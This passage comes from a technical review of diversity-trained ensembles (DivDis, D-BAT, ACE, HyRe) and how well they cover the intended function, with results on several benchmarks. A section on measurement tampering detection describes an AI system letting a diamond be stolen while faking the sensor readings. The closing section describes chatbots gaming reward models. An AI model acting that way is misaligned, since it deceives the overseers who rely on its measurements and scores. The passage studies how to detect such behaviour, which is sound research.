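The first member gets every label wrong, and the others get exactly two right. Any two members agree on either two inputs or none. For example, 1010 and 1100 agree on the first and last inputs, while 1010 and 0101 agree on none.

Flipping the same positions in every string doesn't change how many positions any two strings agree on, so the result holds for any true labels. Flipping the last two positions gives the earlier example, where the true labels were 1100. Two of the members in that example, 1010 and 1001, are statistically independent and balanced between the two labels. They therefore minimise DivDis's penalties on these four inputs, but each matches only two of the four true labels.

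Repeated doubling produces longer examples. Each string gives two strings of twice the length, one made by repeating it and the other by following it with a copy in which every bit is flipped. The strings 0 and 1 become 00, 11, 01 and 10, which become eight strings of length four and then sixteen of length eight. From length two upwards, any two strings of the same length agree on half of their positions or on none. One string serves as the true labels and the others as the members, so 1,024 inputs give 2,047 members.

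The proposition is stated for every n, but its proof relies on strings of this kind, called Hadamard codes, which don't exist for every length. For three inputs the formula gives five members, but at most three can meet the conditions. This gap matters little in practice, because doubling produces arbitrarily long examples. Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for some tasks with more than two labels. With three labels and nine inputs, for instance, there can be 26 members such that no two agree on more than a third of the inputs and none gets more than a third right.

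Adding members beyond 2n − 1 gives only a weak guarantee. When n is a multiple of four, a set of strings in which every pair agrees on at most half of the positions can contain no more than 2n strings. An ensemble of 2n members that meet this condition must therefore include one that gets more than half of the labels right, but perhaps only slightly more.

A useful guarantee would require far more members. With 100 inputs, any single member scores 75% or more on only about 2.8 of every ten million possible true labellings. An ensemble would need at least 3.5 million members to guarantee that one of them scored at least 75% whatever the true labels were.

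The proposition shows that such an ensemble exists, but not that training would produce one. It does mean that we can't infer coverage just because the members fit the training labels and disagree widely, since they may all be wrong. Any confidence that at least one of them is right has to be based on what networks tend to learn.

### Which functions networks favour

In practice, training is much more likely to produce some labellings than others. It rarely produces an arbitrary labelling of 100 photographs, which has no pattern that would carry over to new photographs. If training tends to produce a small set of functions that includes the intended one, an ensemble with a few members may be enough to find it.

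Benoit and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They repeated their CIFAR-10 test, which measures how reliably new networks learn a member's answers. The table gives the results for Waterbirds, using ResNet-50 and two members per ensemble.

| Source of the labels | Agreement between the two new networks | Worst-group accuracy of the source |
|---|---|---|
| True bird labels | 84% | 100% |
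| Random answers on new images | 55% | 50% |
| D-BAT, no pre-training | 89% | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pre-trained on ImageNet | 86% | 59.1% |
| DivDis, no pre-training | 91% | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pre-trained on ImageNet | 86% | 81.3% |

All four ensembles produced members whose answers were far from random, unlike the arbitrary strings in the proof. But without pre-training, the new networks agreed more often on the members' answers than on the true bird labels, and the members were still wrong about most of the worst group. A preference for learnable functions therefore helps only if the intended function is among those preferred.

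ImageNet contains many kinds of birds, so a network pre-trained on it seems to already have features that distinguish them. This makes Waterbirds a favourable test of pre-trained ensembles. The same network may not have equally useful features for tissue samples or X-rays, and success with birds gives little indication of whether it does.

Ordinary photographs also contain learnable patterns that nobody would think to list. Benoit and colleagues report that Atanov and colleagues used an automated search to find many labellings of CIFAR-10 that networks learn reliably but that don't match the human categories. Atanov and colleagues then trained networks on images where one of these labellings agreed with the intended classes, and tested them on images where it disagreed. Accuracy was about 20%, compared with about 80% on an ordinary random split, so the networks were mostly following the other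 labelling.

These splits were deliberately adversarial, and a real dataset might never match such a pattern so exactly. But the result shows that possible shortcuts include features people can't name, as well as ones they can, such as background and colour.

A stronger version of the reply is that networks tend to learn the same concepts people use. Daniels and colleagues appeal to this idea, known as the natural abstractions hypothesis, to justify how ACE places its decision boundaries. If they are right, an ensemble has far fewer functions to cover than counted above. Their experiments are consistent with the hypothesis, but each uses two clear human concepts that the researchers chose in advance. Testing the hypothesis would require data in which many other patterns fit the labels equally well, to see whether the ensemble's members still learned the human concepts.

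### When the planted test is harder than practice

A planted-feature test can also make an ensemble look worse than it would be in practice. Experimenters often choose a shortcut that is very easy to learn, such as a digit recognisable from a few pixels, and make it agree with the intended feature on every training example. A real shortcut may be only slightly easier to learn than the intended feature and have many exceptions. Independently trained networks might then differ in what they learn, or each might learn part of the intended feature.

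In Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments, the starting points differed greatly between datasets. Ordinary networks did no better than guessing on digits joined to vehicles, but much better on three datasets that were not designed to have complete correlations. The table gives the accuracy of a single ordinary network and of the better of two D-BAT members, with unlabelled data from the test distribution.

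| Dataset | Ordinary network | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with exceptions to the correlation | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home, objects in a new visual style | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Camelyon17, cancer in tissue images from another hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |

Office-Home has 65 categories, so 50.4% is also far above chance. The ordinary networks had evidently learned features that remained useful on new data, and a test with an extreme shortcut would have made them look worse. But D-BAT's gains were much smaller than the 23 to 78 points it achieved on planted features, except on Camelyon17, where it removed about two thirds of the errors. So a method's gain on planted features is a poor guide to its gain elsewhere.

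The Camelyon17 result still suggests that disagreement training can help when nobody planted the shortcut. D-BAT reached 88.8% accuracy even when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images. But these scores can't show which feature the better network used, so they are evidence of improved accuracy, not of coverage.

Failing an easy test can be more informative than passing it. Suppose a method that would work on real data has a 95% chance of passing a planted test, while one that wouldn't work has a 60% chance. If the method is initially as likely to work as not, a pass raises the probability that it works from 50% to 61%, but a failure lowers it to 11%. An ensemble that can't separate two known features, even with suitable unlabelled data and well-chosen settings, is unlikely to do better with 100 unknown ones.

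When the planted shortcut is extreme, failing the test is weaker evidence that a method will fail on real data. If only half of the methods that work on real data could pass such a test, and only a fifth of those that don't, a failure would lower the probability that a method works on real data from 50% to 38%, while a pass would raise it to 71%. The 160 independent networks that learned only the digit in the collages are therefore strong evidence about features with a similar difference in difficulty, but weaker evidence about a dataset in which ordinary networks already do well on conflict cases.

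## Tests closer to practice

Real datasets don't come with a list of the features that predict their labels. An experimenter can measure each member's accuracy after a particular change, such as a move to a new hospital, but can't check which of the functions that fit the data are in the ensemble. In Waterbirds-CC, every test image is labelled for both bird and background, so the experimenter can score each member on both. In a collection of tissue images, the only label may be whether the tissue contains a tumour.

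Accuracy at one new hospital only partly shows what a member has learned. Two members that are each 90% accurate could disagree on one image in five. One might recognise tumours but make mistakes on blurred slides, while the other relies on a staining pattern that usually accompanies tumours at that hospital.

Testing at more hospitals raises the chance of exposing a shortcut, but slowly. If a shortcut fails at one hospital in five, an experimenter needs 14 randomly chosen hospitals for a 95% chance of including one where it fails. Most of the tests below use a single new source of data.

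### Tumours at an unseen hospital

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Camelyon17, a tumour-classification dataset with 455,954 labelled training images and 600,030 unlabelled images from a hospital outside the training data. They compared it with published results for five other methods that use unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy on new images from outside the training hospitals.

| Method | How it uses the unlabelled images | Accuracy |
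|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | Trains on its own confident guesses | 67.7% ± 8.2 |
| DANN | Makes the two sets of images hard to tell apart internally | 68.4% ± 9.2 |
| FixMatch | Trains altered images to match its confident guesses | 71.0% ± 4.9 |
| CORAL | Matches the statistics of the two sets internally | 77.9% ± 6.6 |
| NoisyStudent | Trains a new network on an earlier network's guesses | 86.7% ± 1.7 |
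| DivDis | Trains two heads to give independent answers | 90.4% ± 1.8 |

DivDis made about 28% fewer errors than NoisyStudent. The difference of 3.7 points is probably real, since it is roughly twice the spread of either result. But disagreement may not explain all of it, because DivDis also uses labelled target images, 16 by default, to choose between its heads, and its loss term for label proportions could by itself improve accuracy at a new hospital.

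The comparison includes neither an independent ensemble nor a suitable control, which would have the same two heads, unlabelled images and 16 labels, but no penalty for dependence between the heads. It would also help to know the accuracy of the head that DivDis rejected. If both heads scored about 90%, choosing between them contributed little. A large difference would show that the heads had learned different functions, but not which features they used.

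Like D-BAT's gain on the same dataset, the result shows better accuracy at a new hospital but doesn't identify which shortcut, if any, an ordinary network follows.

### Household objects in a new style

The Office-Home results of Benoit and colleagues let us compare the effect of disagreement training with the effect of the choice of network. The table covers all ten of their combinations of architecture and pre-training. The ordinary network is D-BAT's first member, which trains without a disagreement penalty.

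| Network and pre-training | Ordinary network | D-BAT, second member | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16, none | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
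| ResNet-50, trained to resist small malicious changes | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

D-BAT's second member was more accurate than the ordinary network in eight of the ten rows, but the median gain was only about two points. The better DivDis head was less accurate than the ordinary network in seven rows, and its three gains were all with networks that stayed below 30% accuracy. The DivDis comparison is rougher because the ordinary network trained with D-BAT's settings, for 30 or 100 passes through the data, while DivDis trained for 50.

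The choice of network mattered much more than the use of a disagreement method. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the vision transformer, both pre-trained with ImageNet labels, raised ordinary accuracy by 17.6 points. No disagreement method gained more than 6.1 points on any network.

Results with the ResNet-50 with ImageNet labels also show that a method's gain on planted features can be a poor predictor of its gain on natural ones. D-BAT more than doubled this network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC but gave it no gain on Office-Home.

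The number of labels may be part of the reason. When there are two labels and the first member is wrong, a second member that disagrees with it must be right. With Office-Home's 65 labels, disagreement rules out only one of the 64 wrong answers. If the first member calls a photographed kettle a vase, the second can avoid the penalty by calling it a lamp. The ordinary network may also not have been following a shortcut; photographs may just have been harder for it to recognise than the product pictures and clip art it had trained on.

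### Right answers from members that are wrong

Combining members can improve accuracy even on inputs that every member gets wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* explains this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. The test picture is a brown dog on grass, and the models give each animal these scores:

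| Model | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The grass misleads one model and the brown fur misleads the other, but the models predict different wrong animals. Averaging splits the support for the wrong answers and leaves the support for "dog" intact, so the averaged prediction is correct.

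The example also shows how far combined accuracy can exceed best-member accuracy. Suppose that test dogs appear equally often with each of the nine combinations of background and fur, and that the scores always follow the same pattern. Each model is right only when its own spurious feature points to "dog", so each scores 33%. The average fails only when grass occurs with dotted fur or sand with brown fur, so it scores 78%. Neither member follows shape when it conflicts with its own spurious feature, and the average gets every dotted dog on grass wrong, but an experimenter who measured only combined accuracy might conclude that the ensemble had learned to recognise dogs by shape.

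This can't happen with only two labels, because if both members score the wrong label above the right one, so does their average. Most planted-feature tests use two labels, so they can't show this benefit of combining members. Combined accuracy on a dataset with many labels is therefore a particularly poor measure of coverage.

The benefit grows with the number of spurious features. In a larger theoretical example, each model uses two intended features and three spurious ones, with no overlap between the models. Ignoring ties, a single model calls a dog a cow when all three of its spurious features point to "cow". The combined model makes this mistake only when at least five of its six spurious features do. If each feature independently points to "cow" with probability 1/6, the chance of the mistake is 0.46% for one model and 0.07% for the combination. But the combination offers less protection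 if one change of setting alters many features together.

In MultiColorMNIST, the digit dataset with several spurious colours, each image has 32 colour patches, all of which match the digit in training. In the test, each patch has probability p of taking a random colour. The table gives accuracy for two networks with different starting weights and for their combined prediction.

| p | Network 1 | Network 2 | Combined |
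|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

A network that used only the digit's shape would score about the same in every row. Both networks lost about 45 points as the colours became less reliable, so both relied heavily on the patches. Combining them improved the score by up to seven points, even though neither network followed the intended feature. Testing only at p = 0.70 would have given a respectable 78.6% and hidden the reliance on the patches.

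### Combining networks on ImageNet

The same paper examines WiSE-FT, a method that averages the weights of two versions of a network rather than their predictions. The two versions are CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and text, and CLIP after further training on ImageNet. The tests use ImageNet and five variants, including sketches, other artistic depictions and photographs selected for being difficult.

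| Network | ImageNet | Average of five variants |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before further training | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| CLIP after further training | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT, the average of the two | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG, a modified version of WiSE-FT | 81.6% | 64.9% |

Further training improved accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it on the variants. WiSE-FT did better than both of its components, partly by correctly classifying images that both of them got wrong. On two of the variants, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, it beat the better component by 1.1 and 2.4 points. On each, the share of images that only WiSE-FT classified correctly was larger than this gain, so it must also have misclassified some images that the better component got right.

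BANG addresses a difference in confidence. On ImageNet-A, the further-trained network's average confidence was over 70% but its accuracy was only 37%, so its mistakes had too much influence on the average. BANG makes the network less confident during the further training, which raised average accuracy on the variants by 1.9 points.

Some of that improvement could have come from better features, so the researchers tried a simpler change, dividing the weights of the original further-trained network by a constant before averaging. This worked nearly as well as BANG. Dividing weights by a constant doesn't teach a network new features, so an ensemble's accuracy on ImageNet-scale data can rise noticeably while its members' features stay the same.

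These experiments don't train networks to disagree, so they provide no evidence about whether DivDis, D-BAT or ACE would find the intended feature at this scale. They show that a disagreement method tested on ImageNet needs a separate score for each member, because a gain in combined accuracy could come from averaging or better-matched confidence.

### Detecting tampered measurements

Measurement tampering detection, a test from AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), combines a more realistic task with one known shortcut. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and several sensors show whether it is still there. The system could protect the diamond, or it could let someone steal it and tamper with the sensors so that they still show it in place. A classifier trained on the sensor readings might learn to predict whether the diamond is safe, or only whether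 the sensors will show that it is. The classifier must separate real positives, where the outcome is good, from fake positives, where only the measurements look good.

Daniels and colleagues applied ACE and DivDis to two datasets, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, from an existing benchmark. The labelled training data comes from a trusted set where the measurements are always accurate, so good outcomes and good measurements occur together in every labelled example. In the untrusted set, an agent may have tampered with the measurements, and about 10% of the cases are fake positives. ACE and DivDis treat the untrusted set as unlabelled and ignore its measurements.

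The researchers also adapted ACE to the fact that, in this benchmark, the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. The measurements can therefore look good when the outcome is bad, but not the reverse, so the researchers trained the members to disagree in only one way, with the first answering "bad" and the second answering "good". The first member should then be the one that recognises the real outcome, so choosing between the members requires no target labels.

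They fine-tuned two small language models, CodeGen-350M for the vault and Pythia-1B for the stories, and averaged the results over eight random seeds. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a random real positive ranks above a random fake one. ACE did better than DivDis on both datasets, and DivDis did better than the weaker of the benchmark's own methods. The best method on both was a probe for evidence of tampering, which scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on the vault.

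The probe has information that ACE and DivDis don't use. Each case has several measurements, and when an agent manages to alter only some of them, they contradict one another, which gives the probe examples of attempted tampering to learn from. Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could be useful against an agent too skilled to leave such contradictions. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. An experimenter could test it by removing every case with contradictory measurements from the untrusted data and rerunning both methods.

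DivDis's weaker result makes sense because its penalty favours independent members, and a correct pair can't be independent on any useful dataset of this kind. Let t be the share of cases with a good outcome and m the share with good measurements. Good outcomes always come with good measurements, so both are good in a share t of the cases. If the two were independent, that share would be tm, which equals t only if t is zero or m is one. DivDis still beat the weaker methods, so it was useful even though its assumption failed.

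Results on this benchmark can also vary between studies. The probe's scores were well above the 0.95 and 0.86 that the benchmark's creators had reported. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the cause was small differences in how the underlying language models were initialised and in the order of the data, and they warn against comparing their scores directly with the earlier ones. On the stories, the probe's score differed by 0.10 between the two studies, so small differences between methods tested in separate papers are weak evidence that one method is better.

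### What remains controlled in the tampering test

This test is closer to an application than tests on joined pictures are, but the researchers still knew that the measurements could act as a shortcut and mislead the classifier, in which direction, and roughly how often. They set ACE's assumed minimum share of conflict cases to 0.1, which matches the 10% of fake positives. That setting would have been too high if only 2% of the cases had been fake.

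The researchers also needed a trusted set free of tampering. In practice, people would have to verify independently that there was no tampering, perhaps by limiting what the agent could do or by checking each outcome themselves. If some fake positives entered the set, its labels would favour the measurements over the real outcome.

The untrusted cases are also harder. A member could learn to disagree about difficult cases instead of fake ones, even where the outcome and the measurements agree. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but the good scores indicate that ACE mostly avoided it on these two datasets. But the scores measure only one known distinction, so they don't show which other functions the ensemble could have found.

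The test set contains equal numbers of real and fake positives, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be where fakes are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90% of fake positives and 5% of real ones. Its warnings are correct 95% of the time in a balanced set, 67% of the time if one apparently good outcome in ten is fake, and only 15% of the time if one in a hundred is fake. AUROC is the same in all three cases.

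### Reweighting members for a new task

A practitioner who has an ensemble and a few labels from the new setting doesn't have to choose a single member. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, give more weight to the members that do better on those labels. Their method, HyRe, starts with equal weights for K members. If member k makes Lₖ mistakes on the labelled examples, its new weight is

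wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σ exp(−Lᵢ), summed over all K members

so each mistake divides a member's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others. The combined prediction is the weighted average of all the members. The network needs no further training.

One of the main uses is in reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The training labels come from many people with different tastes, so they don't determine what a particular user wants. HyRe adds 100 output heads to a language model with two billion parameters, which increases its size by only 0.03%. The researchers add the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network to each head to stop the heads from converging on the same function. They report that, with five labelled comparisons from each new setting, the ensemble was more accurate than the previous best reward model of that size across 18 settings.

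They also compared the plain average of the heads with the best single head on four tasks where the training data left the desired behaviour unclear, and the best head did better on all four. In a simpler experiment with labellers who had conflicting preferences, the average blended their views. Increasing the diversity of the ensemble made its best member agree more closely with a labeller whose labels it hadn't trained on. This comes close to a coverage test, because the held-out labeller's preferences are a known function for some member to match. But the best of many heads can also score well by luck.

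Reweighting can fail when very few members have learned the intended feature. Suppose one of 100 members follows it perfectly and the other 99 follow the same shortcut. If those 99 each make eight mistakes on 16 labelled examples, the good member receives 97% of the weight. If they each make only two, it receives 7%, and the shortcut still dominates the average. Two mistakes is about what we would expect when one example in ten is a conflict case. The 99 would need to make at least five mistakes each for the good member to outweigh them. Picking the most accurate member, as DivDis does, would succeed if they each made just one.

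### Errors that every member shares

HyRe assumes that the best available function is one of the ensemble's members. That is reasonable when further training is impossible, but it means that reweighting depends entirely on the ensemble's coverage. If every member makes the same mistake on a labelled example, all their scores fall by the same factor, which cancels when HyRe calculates the weights. With two possible labels, no weighting can correct the mistake, because any weighted average of the members' predictions still favours the wrong label.

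Additional training can produce functions that are not already in the ensemble, but it requires more labels. Lee and colleagues found that HyRe did better than further training only when labels from the new setting were scarce. A practitioner could therefore treat a persistent error across all members as a reason to collect more labels and train again.

Comparing the members with each other doesn't reveal errors they all share. In a small regression problem, Lee and colleagues trained 100 models on seven data points and used principal component analysis to find the main ways their predictions varied on 1,000 new inputs. The same analysis could show whether 100 heads represent dozens of different functions or only two or three, and it needs neither labels nor a list of features. But if all the members have learned the same shortcut, it doesn't make their predictions differ, so the analysis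 can't detect it.

Shared errors matter especially for reward models, because developers use these models' scores to train chatbots. Daniels and colleagues cite earlier work that used reward-model ensembles to reduce over-optimisation, in which a chatbot learns to score highly without giving better answers. If one member overrates long answers and the others don't, the developer can notice the disagreement or use it to lower the combined score. If they all overrate long answers, the chatbot can earn a high score from every member by writing more. Training then rewards the answers that the ensemble overrates, and the members' agreement makes the score look trustworthy.
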